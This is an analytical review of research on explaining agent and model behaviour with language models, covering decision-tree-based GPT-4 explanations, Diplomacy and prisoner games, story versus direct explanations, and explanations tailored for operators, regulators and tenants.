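Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) use freer language on a similar task in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*. In a simulated building of 20 rooms, a robot engineer clears rubble and a robot medic rescues the victims underneath. The researchers first train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no checks, to imitate each robot. They then ask GPT-4 to explain a move from the list of checks that led the tree to it, such as whether room (2, 2) contains rubble. A typical explanation is that the engineer is moving east to get closer to the rubble in room (2, 2).

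The explanation therefore describes the decision tree that imitates the robot. In the follow-up, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the tree chose the same action as the robot 83% to 100% of the time. The program explains only moves on which the two agree, but they can agree for different reasons. Answers about what the robot would have done in another situation also depend on the tree. GPT-4 answers from the list without running anything, whereas AXIS would have run a simulation. The group's later paper, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), states that a decision tree does not explicitly model causality and presents the result as "possible intent".

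In the 2023 studies, people chose between explanations. In the first, 32 participants picked the more helpful explanation from each pair for ten moves. They preferred GPT-4's text to a template that listed the tree's checks, and they didn't prefer a human expert's text to GPT-4's. The template was a weak comparison, because it often included unhelpful facts such as which rooms a robot was not in.

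In the second study, 40 participants made 1,106 such choices. Zhang and colleagues added explanations that GPT-4 wrote from a few examples of the robot's behaviour, without the tree. Participants preferred the version with the tree. This time they also saw what the robots did next, so they could check some of the claims. Both studies measured how good participants thought the explanations were, not how much they understood.

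### Did readers notice invented content?

About half of the explanations written without the tree contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between how often people chose explanations with these errors and how often they chose explanations without them. They suggest that people may not mind the errors or may not notice them. In the paper's introduction, they mention only the second possibility and present it as something the study observed.

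The result doesn't fully support either reading. Nobody compared a correct explanation with the same explanation containing an error. People compared each explanation without the tree to one with the tree. The researchers then compared the outcomes for two sets of explanations that also differed in other ways, including which moves they explained. If people disliked explanations without the tree because they were vague, invented details might have made some of those explanations seem more helpful, hiding a real dislike of errors.

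A non-significant result also doesn't show that the two sets were equal. If a third of the choices involved these explanations and half of those contained errors, the comparison has about 184 choices on each side. It could then miss a difference of up to 10 percentage points, or a larger one if each person's choices tended to agree with one another. Participants were also not told to look for mistakes.

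A developer who had relied on people's preferences in this study to screen out invented content would have had no reason to reject the faulty half. In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues report that laypeople tended to struggle to identify invented facts, which makes the second reading more likely.

An explanation can be wrong about the reason for a robot's behaviour and still help a reader predict its next move, so scored predictions are not a complete safeguard either. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict each robot's next move from its own explanation. One robot ignored victims and rubble and followed a fixed route. Without the tree, GPT-4 predicted this robot's next move correctly in 65% of cases because it had noticed that the robot moves north and south, but it never gave the correct reason. Across all the tests, invented content did not correlate significantly with prediction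 accuracy.

The rates of invented content were measured on GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models may do better. With the tree, at most 15% of GPT-4's explanations contained invented content in any test condition.

The 2025 paper does include a scored test with people. Participants predicted the agent's future actions more accurately with the explanations than without them, and found them as helpful for making predictions as a human expert's explanations. This test is better evidence of understanding than a choice between two texts.

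Zhang and colleagues let ten people question GPT-4 in a chat window after reading an explanation. Participants found the chat helpful when the robots explored every room before rescuing anyone, which they hadn't expected, but unnecessary when the robots rescued victims on sight. This fits well with Miller's account of contrast and suggests, though from a very small sample, that a short answer is enough until the behaviour surprises the reader.

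### When the agents are rivals

The rescue robots share a goal. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose interests partly conflict, so a reader also needs to know who is helping whom.

Their main test case is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each command a great power in Europe before the First World War and all move at the same time. In the version they use, players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. In the second game, Communicate Out of Prison, three robbery suspects send each other private messages, and then each suspect declares each of the other two innocent or guilty. They each get 5 years in prison if they all declare each other innocent, and 20 if they all accuse each other. If two clear each other and accuse the third, those two go free and the third gets 20 years.

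GPT-4 played the three suspects as a con artist, a politician and a trusting "simple person". Once the suspects have finished exchanging messages, accusing both of the others is always at least as good as any other declaration. The con artist mostly accused both, but still received sentences totalling 660 years over 40 games, compared with 140 for the politician and 120 for the simple person, because the other two had usually teamed up against it.

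Orner and colleagues explain a move or message in three ways, which differ in how much they say about causes.

The program estimates each player's expected result by fixing one agent's action in a simulator, letting the others follow their policies, and averaging the outcomes. Because this is an intervention, comparing two actions gives a causal finding, as long as the simulator is right. In one test, the politician sent the simple person either a friendly message or a very hostile one. The friendly message led to an expected 5 years for the politician, 2 for the simple person and 17 for the con artist. The hostile one led to 14, 18 and 0 years, respectively.

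Arrows on the Diplomacy board show the other players' most probable moves. For a single turn, this forecast would be the same, apart from chance, whatever the player did, because everyone moves at once and the algorithm samples the other players' moves before it inserts the player's fixed move. Orner and colleagues describe the arrows as the likely moves if the player takes a given action, which makes them sound like reactions to it.

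To measure shared interests, the program simulates the game many times without fixing anything and calculates how closely two players' results rise and fall together. It treats a pair with a high correlation as friends and a pair with a negative correlation as enemies. The correlation does not show that one player's actions caused the other's results. If Russia's attacks hurt both Austria and Turkey, for example, Austria's and Turkey's results will rise and fall together even if neither ever helps the other. Competition alone also lowers the correlations. When seven players with equally variable results divide a fixed total, the average correlation between them is −1/6, however friendly they are. Orner and colleagues say the correlation measures friendliness only if one player's actions can be assumed to affect the other's results.

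The correlations roughly match human opinion. Two Diplomacy players named the friendliest and most hostile powers in 30 positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the program's rankings scored 0.66 to 0.81 against the players' choices, while random rankings scored about 0.55 to 0.58. The two players agreed with each other to a similar degree.

### Changed minds about moves and friends

For the Diplomacy study, Orner and colleagues recruited 26 people who knew the rules and analysed the answers of 23. Each participant saw three positions, each with two possible strategies. They said how willing they were to choose each strategy, read an explanation and answered again. Participants did not go on to play from these positions.

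After the explanations, between 57% and 65% of participants, depending on the type of explanation, were more willing to choose the better strategy, and 17% or fewer were less willing. Orner and colleagues interpret this as better performance. But "better" means the strategy with the higher expected result in their own simulations, and two of the three types of explanation displayed that result. The shift towards the strategy that the program had marked as best shows that people could read the display and were inclined to believe it. The study included no explanations with wrong numbers, so it didn't test whether people could also reject them.

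The researchers also asked participants whether they understood how each strategy affects allies and enemies. The share who gave a higher answer than before was 23% after the probable moves alone, 36% after the expected results and shared interests, and 41% after all three. These answers are people's opinions of their own understanding, which can stay much the same while their scores double, as in the rescue studies.

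The second study used the game Communicate Out of Prison and had 38 participants, all graduate students in computer science. It left out the probable moves because they could be misleading in this game. Taking GPT-4's most likely reply at each step led to an outcome that never occurred when the researchers let its replies vary.

Participants read the messages so far and two candidates for the next one. After seeing the expected prison years and friendliness scores, they moved towards the better message in 73% of cases, and their view of who was more friendly and trustworthy changed in the predicted direction in 59%. In 30% of cases, they rated their own understanding of how the messages influence the others higher than before.

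The question about friendliness tests little more than whether participants can read the screen. One published screen lists agent B's friendliness as −0.484 and agent C's as 0.484, followed by the question of whether B is "more trustworthy and friendly" than C. A participant can answer by comparing the two numbers, without thinking about the conversation. The numbers also don't measure trustworthiness, which readers need to judge separately in a game where messages can mislead, because an agent whose interests match yours today may still be lying to you. It would have been better to hide the scores and ask participants whom each agent was going to accuse. The researchers could have checked the answers by letting the game finish.

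GPT-4 followed the display more readily than people did. In a parallel test, it chose the better message in 275 of 300 cases with the explanation and 141 of 300 without it.

The choice of participants probably helped as well. The explanations were heat maps and numbers with no sentences, and computer science graduates are used to reading correlations. Even so, five of the 38 said they hadn't understood the explanation. The researchers dropped them from the analysis, though they may have been the most informative participants for a study of whether explanations help people understand. If those five had stayed in without changing their minds, the 73% would fall to about 63%, assuming that everyone judged the same number of messages.

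## Story or direct statement: an experiment with 240 readers

In the rescue-robot studies, the explanation that people understood better also contained more of the relevant facts, so we can't tell how much the wording mattered. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to give two groups of readers the same facts in different forms. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this with direct statements and stories.

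### What makes an explanation a story

A narrative explanation, or story, has characters with goals and describes events in order, each leading to the next. Suppose a parcel in a warehouse arrives ten minutes late. A list of causes in ordinary prose might read: "The parcel was late because robot 1 stopped in a doorway and because robot 2 didn't use the other corridor." A story might read: "Robot 2 had to bring a parcel to the loading bay by noon. On the way, it found robot 1 standing in a doorway. It waited there for ten minutes, and the parcel arrived late." The story shows that robot 2 was responding to robot 1, while the list gives two causes without connecting them.

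*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* makes a similar distinction between descriptions and narratives. It gives narratives four properties: a continuous structure, cause-and-effect mechanisms, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. In its example, a model rates a loan applicant as a good credit risk. The description lists the inputs with their scores, starting with the credit amount at +0.13. In the narrative, the credit amount first "pushes the decision toward bad credit risk", then the applicant's age pulls it back, and the fact that she rents reduces the concern further.

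The narrative is easier to follow, partly because it explains that the credit amount counted against the applicant, which the description leaves out. But it also puts the effects in a made-up order. The scores are Shapley values, which average over all possible orders, so no effect came first. A made-up order may do little harm in a loan decision, but readers of a story about several agents would take the order of events as fact.

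### Stories written from model scores

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced XAIstories, in which GPT-4 turns the output of an explanation method into a story. One version uses SHAP, which assigns a Shapley value to each input to a prediction. They prompt GPT-4 to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences, ending with a summary.

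Members of the public found these stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. In another survey, 68 people played a bank employee and answered questions about credit decisions, using a story for some and a SHAP chart for others. With stories, 83.8% chose the right one-sentence summary of a decision, compared with 33.8% with charts. Stories also helped people predict how changes to two inputs would affect the decision (64.7% against 48.5% with charts). When people made the credit decision themselves, they agreed with the model 44.1% of the time, whether they had a story or a chart.

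This is good evidence that people understand text better than an unfamiliar chart, but it doesn't show that a story is better than a plain list, because the survey didn't include a list. The summary question also favoured the stories, since each story was supposed to end with a summary. Although 72.1% of participants preferred the stories for speed, participants took about 11% longer to answer with them.

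Some published stories contain claims that aren't in the analysis. In one, a loan applicant lives in his own house, though the data list him as renting. In another case, an image classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile. The analysis found only that blurring a cloud changed the classifier's answer, but GPT-4 added that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch.

A program can catch the error about the house by comparing the text with the data, but the missile trail is harder to check. *How good is my story?* (2024) treats such additions as assumptions, which can't be checked against the original explanation. Five data scientists surveyed by Martens and colleagues raised the same problem, and one comment described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

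*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to write texts and another to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. It calls the texts narratives, but most are descriptions of one or two sentences, with no characters or events, such as a statement that the living space raises a house's predicted price by about $16,400.

Adding five hand-written examples to the prompt raised the average fluency grade from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4, but lowered the average accuracy grade from 4.0 to 3.1. Part of the drop may come from grading errors, since a correct sentence about a poisonous mushroom was marked inaccurate. The grader's accuracy grades had matched people's on 96% of 50 test cases, but Zytek and colleagues had used the same 50 cases to adjust its prompt.

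Critics can improve accuracy, depending on what they check. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system in which one model drafts a story about the four most important inputs. Another model extracts the rank, direction and value that the story gives each input, and a simple rule compares these with the SHAP table. The first model then revises the story. The check initially flagged 30 of 100 stories as unfaithful. After two revisions, the best design reduced this to 3.

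He and Martens also tried adding a critic that looked for awkward transitions and poor logical flow. With this critic, 25 to 28 stories were still unfaithful at the end, because it sometimes suggested regrouping the inputs or reversing an effect to match common sense. The drafting model could also reverse an effect on its own. In one case, the analysis showed that a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the model wrote the opposite.

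A story can also pass the check despite containing inventions. One such story links a football team's 22 fouls to "poor discipline", a trait that isn't in the SHAP table. Both this study and *Explingo* scored texts automatically, so neither shows what readers would have understood.

### One list of facts, two texts

Deng and colleagues built a system called CoNS-Explorer, which writes a direct text and a story from the same list of causal facts. Like MACIE, it uses a causal graph and equations, but here the researchers supply and review them. It then works in six steps:

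1. The program checks that the graph has no loops and that the units and values are valid.
2. It carries out a fixed intervention, such as raising tutoring from 5.23 to 10 hours a week, and recalculates only the variables that depend on it.
3. It writes the fact list, which includes each relationship and its direction, the values before and after, the variables that didn't change, and the limits of the model.
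4. A language model writes a text from this list. It can't change the numbers or the causal relationships.
5. Fixed rules check the text's entities, numbers and directions, whether it covers the facts, and whether it makes unsupported causal claims.
6. Researchers check that the text reads naturally and doesn't present the fictional setting as a guarantee about the real world.

The direct text names the variables and states how they are related. The story needs a clearly fictional character, a practical goal, a starting situation, a trigger, and a series of changes that follows the arrows in the graph. A list of causes with a person's name added doesn't count as a story.

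The story and the direct text give the same facts in different ways. The direct text uses terms such as "common cause" and "control", while the story conveys relationships through the order of events. The experiment therefore compares two complete texts and can't isolate the effect of characters or plot. The texts in each pair were similar in length, differing by less than 10%.

### Six questions, mostly too easy

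Deng and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to the direct text or the story, 120 to each. Participants read about two subjects, tutoring and monetary policy, and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Everyone also saw the causal graph and the numbers. No group saw these without a text, so the experiment can't show whether either text helped.

The questions covered three types of reasoning, with one question per subject for each type:

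- **Common causes.** Students who get more tutoring have lower scores overall, but the pattern reverses among students with similar earlier scores, because earlier scores affect both tutoring and later results.
- **Selection by outcome.** Looking only at the students with the highest final scores can create a link between two causes that don't affect each other.
- **Total effects.** Tutoring affects scores partly by changing how much students study on their own. Holding self-study constant removes that part of tutoring's effect.

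The table gives the overall results. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and an odds ratio above 1 means the odds were higher with the story than with the direct statement.

| Measure | Direct text | Story | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 87.9% | 91.5% | 3.6 points |
| Average score out of 6 | 5.28 | 5.49 | p = 0.21 |
| Primary model | | | Odds ratio 1.55 (95% interval 0.34 to 7.10) |
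| Secondary model | | | Odds ratio 1.89 (95% interval 1.02 to 3.48) |

The story had a significant advantage over direct statement in the secondary model, but in the primary model its plausible effects ranged from cutting the odds of a right answer by two thirds to multiplying them by seven.

### Why the two models disagree

The primary model estimates how a text changes an individual reader's odds of answering correctly, and allows for some readers being better at the questions than others. This effect was hard to estimate because 76.7% of participants got all six questions right, and only about 56 people made any mistakes. A reader with a perfect score may have only just managed it or may have found the questions trivial, so the score is little evidence of how much the text helped.

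The secondary model compares the odds between the two groups as a whole. It allows for the six answers from each reader being related, but doesn't estimate each reader's ability.

These two odds ratios can differ even when both models are right. Suppose half the readers have a 50% chance of answering correctly and half have a 99% chance, and a text triples each reader's odds. The group's accuracy rises from 74.5% to about 87.3%, an odds ratio of only 2.4 for the group. In general, the ratio for individuals is further from 1 than the ratio for the group.

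But here the ratio for individuals is closer to 1, so this can't explain the secondary model's larger estimate. The raw percentages also give an odds ratio of only about 1.5. The larger estimate probably depends on how the secondary model weights easy and hard questions.

The conclusion should rest on the primary model because Deng and colleagues chose it as their only confirmatory test. They describe the secondary model as a sensitivity check and "not a replacement" for the primary one. Researchers who run several analyses and rely on whichever is significant will too often report effects that don't exist. The simple comparison of average scores also showed no significant difference.

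The primary model underestimates how well story readers did, predicting that they would get 87.2% of answers right when they got 91.5%. Its 95% interval for the difference between the groups, −0.48 to 3.25 percentage points, doesn't include the observed difference of 3.6. An interval calculated from the average scores is easier to interpret and runs from about −2 to +9 points.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the story had "a positive but modest association" with accuracy. This is a stronger claim than their primary test supports. The experiment didn't show that stories help overall, but it didn't rule out a useful benefit either.

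### Where the story may have helped

Most of the difference came from the two questions about total effects. In the secondary model, the story raised accuracy on these by 9 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 15), which accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.22-question gap in average scores. The primary model's estimate was also in the story's favour (odds ratio 6.82), but it wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In both models, the story's effect differed between types of question.

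Deng and colleagues suggest that a sequence of events helps readers remember the steps between a cause and its outcome. A reader who has followed a student from more tutoring to less self-study may notice what is lost when self-study is held constant. This is plausible, but the experiment had only two questions, so a helpful phrase in one of the stories could have had the same effect. The researchers call for a preregistered replication with more and harder questions.

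Participants also rated their experience on seven-point scales. Story readers felt more present in the situation (5.77 against 5.22), the only reliable difference among the six ratings. Differences in vividness, ease of reading and trust in the model were not significant, though trust was slightly lower among story readers. The story therefore had a clearer effect on readers' sense of presence than on how many questions they got right.

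### Graph first, then text

In a second study, 24 other people with little or no training in causal inference or statistics worked through six tasks about rice farming, tutoring and supply chains. They could switch between the graph, the direct text and the story. The researchers recorded what the participants did and interviewed them.

All 24 participants relied on the graph or its numbers to understand the basic structure. Many changed one variable, watched which others changed, and followed the arrows. They turned to the text when the graph left something unclear. Twenty used the direct text to check a direction, a condition or a step in the reasoning. One participant used it whenever they couldn't tell whether an arrow stood for a positive or negative effect. A plus or minus sign on the arrow might have made this clear without any text.

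Stories were most useful for unfamiliar subjects. One participant didn't understand why a larger leaf area in rice was linked to lodging (the plants falling over) until the story made the connection clear. But the same participant complained that the story contained unnecessary information, and seven participants in total found the stories distracting. Another never opened the story.

Deng and colleagues report that 23 participants either used the story or recognised its value, while 20 used the direct text. These counts don't show that the story was more popular, because recognising its value was enough to be counted, whereas the direct text's count includes only people who used it. The study also doesn't report how many of the participants' judgments were correct, so it doesn't show which text helped them reach the right answer.

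Neither text was always enough when several causes had opposing effects. Seventeen participants mentioned this kind of difficulty or wanted to hold some variables constant. One asked what factor A would do to factor B if everything else stayed the same. Another simulation could answer that question, but a longer story wouldn't. When the interviewers asked about an ideal explanation, 21 participants wanted more detail to appear in layers or on demand.

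### What changes when the characters are agents

Neither study involved agents that respond to one another. The experiment's questions were about tutoring and interest rates, and its participants already had to understand correlation and what it means to control for a variable. We can only infer how well stories would explain the behaviour of a group of robots, or how well they would work for readers without that background.

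If stories help readers follow a chain of causes, they might also help when the chain runs through several agents. The warehouse story shows that robot 2 waited because robot 1 was in the doorway, which a list of removal effects would leave out. Part of robot 1's effect on the delivery passed through robot 2's response, just as part of tutoring's effect passed through self-study.

The warehouse story also shows how a story can make one cause look like the only one. The parcel would have arrived on time if robot 2 had used the other corridor, but the story doesn't mention that corridor. A reader would probably blame robot 1, and a manager might reprogram it even though changing robot 2's route would be easier. The list of causes is duller but includes both options.

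Redundant agents are even harder to explain in a story. Suppose robot 1 closes a valve and prevents a flood, but robot 2 would have closed it a moment later. "Robot 1 closed the valve, and the room stayed dry" is true, but robot 1's removal effect is zero. Because robot 2 did nothing, the story would naturally leave it out, and a reader could easily conclude that the room would have flooded without robot 1. To correct this, the writer has to interrupt the story to say what robot 2 would have done.

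A story may also invent intentions. The characters and goals in CoNS-Explorer are openly fictional, but giving a real agent a goal makes a factual claim. "Robot 2 had to bring a parcel by noon" is fine if the task log confirms it, but "robot 1 refused to move" attributes a motive that no removal effect can support. The football team's "poor discipline" is a similar unsupported claim. Miller found that people prefer deliberate actions as causes, so readers may accept such claims readily, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

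The way a language model tells a story can also depend on whom the story is about. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a language model to explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. They disclosed characteristics such as a person's sex or race to the model, withheld them, or swapped them for others. When given these characteristics, the model explained less to some groups or described them more negatively. Something similar might happen if the prompt identifies one agent as an older version or names the company it comes from. A developer could test for this by swapping the agents' names, keeping the findings the same, and checking that only the names in the story change.

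A shared fact list could prevent many of these errors if it also recorded when each agent acted, what it observed, its task, and which agents were available as backups. Whenever a story says that one agent acted "because" another did, a rule could check for a simulation in which the earlier action was changed, since the order of events alone doesn't justify the word. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* quotes the same principle from the philosophy of science, that a list of earlier events may explain nothing unless they were causally relevant.

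The interviews suggest giving readers a short direct statement first and letting them open the story if they need it. For the late parcel, the statement could be "The parcel would have arrived on time if robot 1 hadn't stopped in the doorway, or if robot 2 had used the other corridor." The story could then explain how the two robots got stuck there.

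## One finding written for different readers

A short statement with more detail on demand works only if the statement answers the reader's question, and different readers have different questions about the same causal finding. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) lists five groups of stakeholders from IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency: end users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. The developers who build the agents are a sixth group.

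### What changes from reader to reader

In the earlier example of redundancy, either of two robots can close a valve alone. In this version, closing the valve keeps leaks from flooding the flat below. The operator asks whether she can switch one robot off, a safety regulator asks whether the building would then still have a backup, and the tenant of the flat asks whether her home is safe.

The readers can also act on the answer in different ways. The operator controls the robots, the regulator can require a second robot or more tests, and the tenant can complain or buy insurance.

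The regulator probably knows the term "baseline". The tenant shouldn't have to learn it, but she does need to know whether the idle robot used for comparison stands clear of the valve or blocks it.

Readers need different amounts of detail about uncertainty, depending on what they are responsible for. If a robot fails in 1% of leaks, an operator who sees one leak in ten years will probably never see it fail. A regulator whose rules cover 5,000 leaks a year should expect about 50 floods. All three readers need the failure rate, but the regulator also needs to know how the analyst estimated it.

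*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes similar differences in format. Developers often prefer numbers that help them debug, operators want something they can read quickly, and people subject to a decision need plain language that connects the decision to their lives.

### What experts expect people to ask

Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, studied planners, programs that compute collision-free routes for many robots at once. They interviewed four experts from warehouse automation, mining, construction and computer games for about an hour each. Ten experts then filled in a questionnaire.

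The resulting list has more than 20 questions. Some are about a single event, such as why a robot waited so long, and others are about a pattern, such as why the same area is always congested. The list also includes the question from the manager with two agents, "why do I need this many agents?"

The experts also suggested who would want explanations. In warehouses, on-site engineers repairing a robot or closing an aisle might want to know why robots are misbehaving, and layout designers might want to know which shelves to move. In computer games, designers look for characters that take unnatural routes. Developers in every setting would use explanations, mainly to find bugs and compare algorithms.

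Some participants asked for advice, such as how to change a layout to reduce congestion. Brandao and colleagues converted these requests into why-questions, because researchers usually define explanations as answers to "why". The converted questions leave out the decision the participant has to make. Although "Because there are too many robots" explains the congestion, it doesn't help a layout designer who can move shelves but can't remove robots.

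The researchers prompted comments by showing respondents explanations from simple prototypes. One prototype forces a robot onto the route the user expected, solves the whole planning problem again and checks whether the result is worse. This is an intervention, but the user learns only that "the cost would be higher". Respondents wanted to know which other robots the change would affect. They also pointed out that one robot blocking a path can cause a long chain of delays, so an explanation should identify the event that started the chain.

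One interviewee thought that, for people who work beside robots, it might be more urgent to make the robots behave as people expect, so that nobody needs an explanation, than to provide explanations.

All the participants were experts. Three of the four interviewees worked in industry and the other was a professor. Seven of the ten questionnaire respondents were university faculty, a postdoc or PhD students. Brandao and colleagues leave on-site engineers, game designers and lay users to later studies. Their results are therefore good evidence of what developers want to know, but they support only informed guesses about everyone else.

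Developers can misjudge other readers. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations for end users, and the researchers judged 88% of the explanations likely to be incomprehensible to people without machine learning expertise. Many resembled internal documentation and used terms such as "confusion matrix".

### One refusal at three levels

*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes the same event separately for developers, designers and end users. The method covers agents programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions (the courses of action they have committed to). A program logs what happens inside the agent and combines the log entries into more general events for designers. A further step would turn those into events that end users recognise.

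In their example, a household robot brings its owner beer but refuses once he reaches a daily limit. The three accounts run roughly as follows:

| Reader | Why the robot refused |
|---|---|
| End user | The robot could not meet the request because of the daily limit. |
| Designer | The robot had no plan it could use to deliver the beer, so it followed its plan for handling that failure. |
| Developer | A list of 12 events, from the owner's message through the choice of plan to the refusal and the removal of the goal. |

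To keep the levels consistent, Yan and colleagues require every causal link at one level to have matching links at the level below, which rules out a reason invented for one audience. For example, if the designer's version attributes the refusal to a failed goal, the log entries behind the failed goal must also explain the log entries behind the refusal.

The rule compares causal links, so it can't detect a contradiction about the outcome. In the published example, the designer reads that the robot could not accomplish the goal, but the developer's list ends with the robot removing the goal "because the goal is achieved". The programming language probably counts a handled failure as a completed goal. A developer who counted achieved goals would therefore overestimate how many beers the robot delivered.

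Another discrepancy appears only in the code. The refusal message gives the limit as ten beers a day, but the printed program refuses only if the owner has already had more than ten. The robot would therefore deliver an eleventh beer before telling him it can't give him more than ten.

Changes in wording can also add meaning. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the method, which gives designers sentences in the first person. When a goal fails and the program removes it, the developer reads just that, but the designer reads "I gave up desire", which suggests a choice.

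Yan and colleagues have not tested any of these accounts on readers. Their prototype produces accounts for developers and designers, and the end user's version is only an example. In a summary presented under the same title at AAMAS, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) still leave the end user's version to future work and explain only one agent at a time.

Yan, Burattini and colleagues extend the design to groups in *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, although they have not finished building it. In their example, an owner hires several companies to build a house. The explanation for the owner is that the house was late because laying the floors took longer than expected. The explanation for a developer adds that company E had a deadline of 20 February for the floors and laid them on 25 February.

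An owner who wants compensation needs the company's name and the five days, but the version written for him leaves out both. Plain vocabulary doesn't require omitting such facts. His version also assumes that the house would have been finished on time if the floors had been. That is true only if later jobs had to wait for the floors, which a simulation could check.

### A fixed card, a plan, a writer and a reviewer

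Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system called XstrAI that explains a medical risk prediction to clinicians, patients and data scientists. It uses three language-model agents to write the text, but what it explains is one prediction by one model, not the behaviour of a group. It works in four steps:

1. A card records the prediction, the person's data, the SHAP score of each factor and the kinds of claim that the text must not make. All three versions use the same card.
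2. A planning agent decides on the order, tone and cautions for one audience.
3. A writing agent drafts the text from the card and the plan.
4. A reviewing agent checks the draft against the card and can send it back up to twice.

The reviewer's instructions prohibit treatment advice and any claim that a factor causes the disease. This restriction suits SHAP scores, which describe how the model reached its prediction rather than what would happen if the patient changed. For causal findings about agents, the card would instead need to list the interventions that support them.

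In one published case, the reviewer caught a draft that gave high blood pressure and gender as reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had pushed the prediction the other way. It didn't catch every problem of this kind, as the results for the patient texts suggest:

| Measure | Clinician text | Data scientist text | Patient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that match the card, according to fixed rules | 98% | 89% | 38% |
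| The same, according to a language model | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Average rise in the order of factors a patient could change | 0.01 places | 0.00 places | 0.62 places |
| Reading level in US school grades | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Readers' rating of their own understanding (1–5) | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Readers' rating of trust (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The fixed rules match particular phrases, so they miss directions that a text expresses in other words. The language model is the fairer check, but it found the right direction for only 70% of the factors in the patient texts. The other directions may have been reversed, missing or too vague to extract. Texts from a single prompt that just named the patient as the audience scored 99% on the same check. Yet the language models that Musicco and colleagues used as judges preferred XstrAI's patient texts to the single-prompt texts.

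The patient texts also deliberately move up factors that a patient could change, such as body mass index. A patient could easily conclude from this order that losing weight would lower her risk more than anything else, even though the card prohibits that causal claim.

Five medical specialists, five data professionals and five lay people acting as patients rated the texts. The lay people rated whether an explanation would help them understand "my health situation", although the cases came from public datasets, not their own records.

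The readers didn't answer any comprehension questions. Each group also read only the texts written for it, so the ratings can't show whether tailoring helped. The clinicians, for example, might have rated the patient texts just as highly.

### The valve finding for three readers

The redundant pair shows what a shared card has to preserve. Suppose an analyst simulates 200 leaks in each of four set-ups. The valve closes in all 200 when both robots work, when only robot 1 works, and when only robot 2 works, but in none when neither works. In the baseline, each robot is off and parked clear of the valve. Even with no failures in 200 simulations, a robot working alone could still fail in up to about 1.5% of leaks (the upper 95% limit).

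- **Operator:** "You can switch off either robot, but not both. Park it clear of the valve. The other robot closed the valve in all 200 simulated leaks, but it could still fail in up to 1.5% of leaks, and you would have no backup. With both robots off, the valve never closed."
- **Regulator:** "The valve closed in 200 of 200 simulated leaks with both robots working, and in 200 of 200 with either robot off and parked clear of the valve. With both off, it closed in 0 of 200. The robots are redundant (interaction effect −100 percentage points). One robot alone could fail in up to 1.5% of leaks (upper 95% limit, assuming an accurate simulator). The simulations did not include faults that stop both robots at once, such as a power cut."
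- **Tenant:** "Either of two robots can close the valve that keeps leaks out of your flat. If one is off and out of the way, the other should still close it. It did so in all 200 simulated leaks, but it could fail in up to 15 leaks out of 1,000. With both robots off, the valve never closed. You can ask the building manager whether both are on."

| | Must stay identical | May vary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One working robot is enough, and none is not | "Redundant" or "either can close it" |
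| Size | 200 of 200 with one or two robots, 0 of 200 with none | Counts, percentages or words such as "all" and "never" |
| Uncertainty | One robot could fail in up to 1.5% of leaks | "15 out of 1,000", and how much the text says about the method |
| Baseline | The idle robot is off and clear of the valve | Whether the text uses the word "baseline" |

The sentence order and the suggested action may also vary. A writer may leave a fact out of one version only if it wouldn't change that reader's answer or decision. Power cuts appear only in the regulator's version because she can require a separate power supply. If power cuts often happened during leaks, the tenant would need to know too, since a second robot wouldn't protect her.

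If her flat had flooded last week, none of the three versions would explain why. The analyst would have to examine the record of that leak.

### Should each group get its own version?

A single text for all readers can answer only one reader's question first. If the tenant has to read about interaction effects before the sentence about her flat, she may stop reading too soon. Separate versions let each reader start with the decision they face.

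But versions written for different readers may also give them incompatible accounts. The operator might read that one robot is enough while the tenant reads that two robots protect her flat. Both statements are true, but the tenant would have good reason to feel misled when she learned that one of the robots had been off for a year. A shared card helps if someone checks that the versions give the same outcomes and numbers as well as the same causal links. Publishing the versions side by side would let readers find any remaining contradictions.

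The choice of what to emphasise can also serve whoever pays for the explanation. An interviewee told Brandao and colleagues that explanations could show managers that a planner is optimising the measures they care about as far as it can. This assumes that the planner performs well before anyone has checked, and a manager whose planner performs badly needs to know that. XstrAI's planning agent is instructed to use "non-alarming" wording for patients. An operator could use the same instruction to play down the tenant's dependence on a single robot.

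Requiring every version to give the same direction, size, uncertainty and baseline makes this harder, because the operator can't drop the 1.5% or the case with both robots off. She can still put them last, so a tenants' representative should approve the tenants' version before she sends it out.

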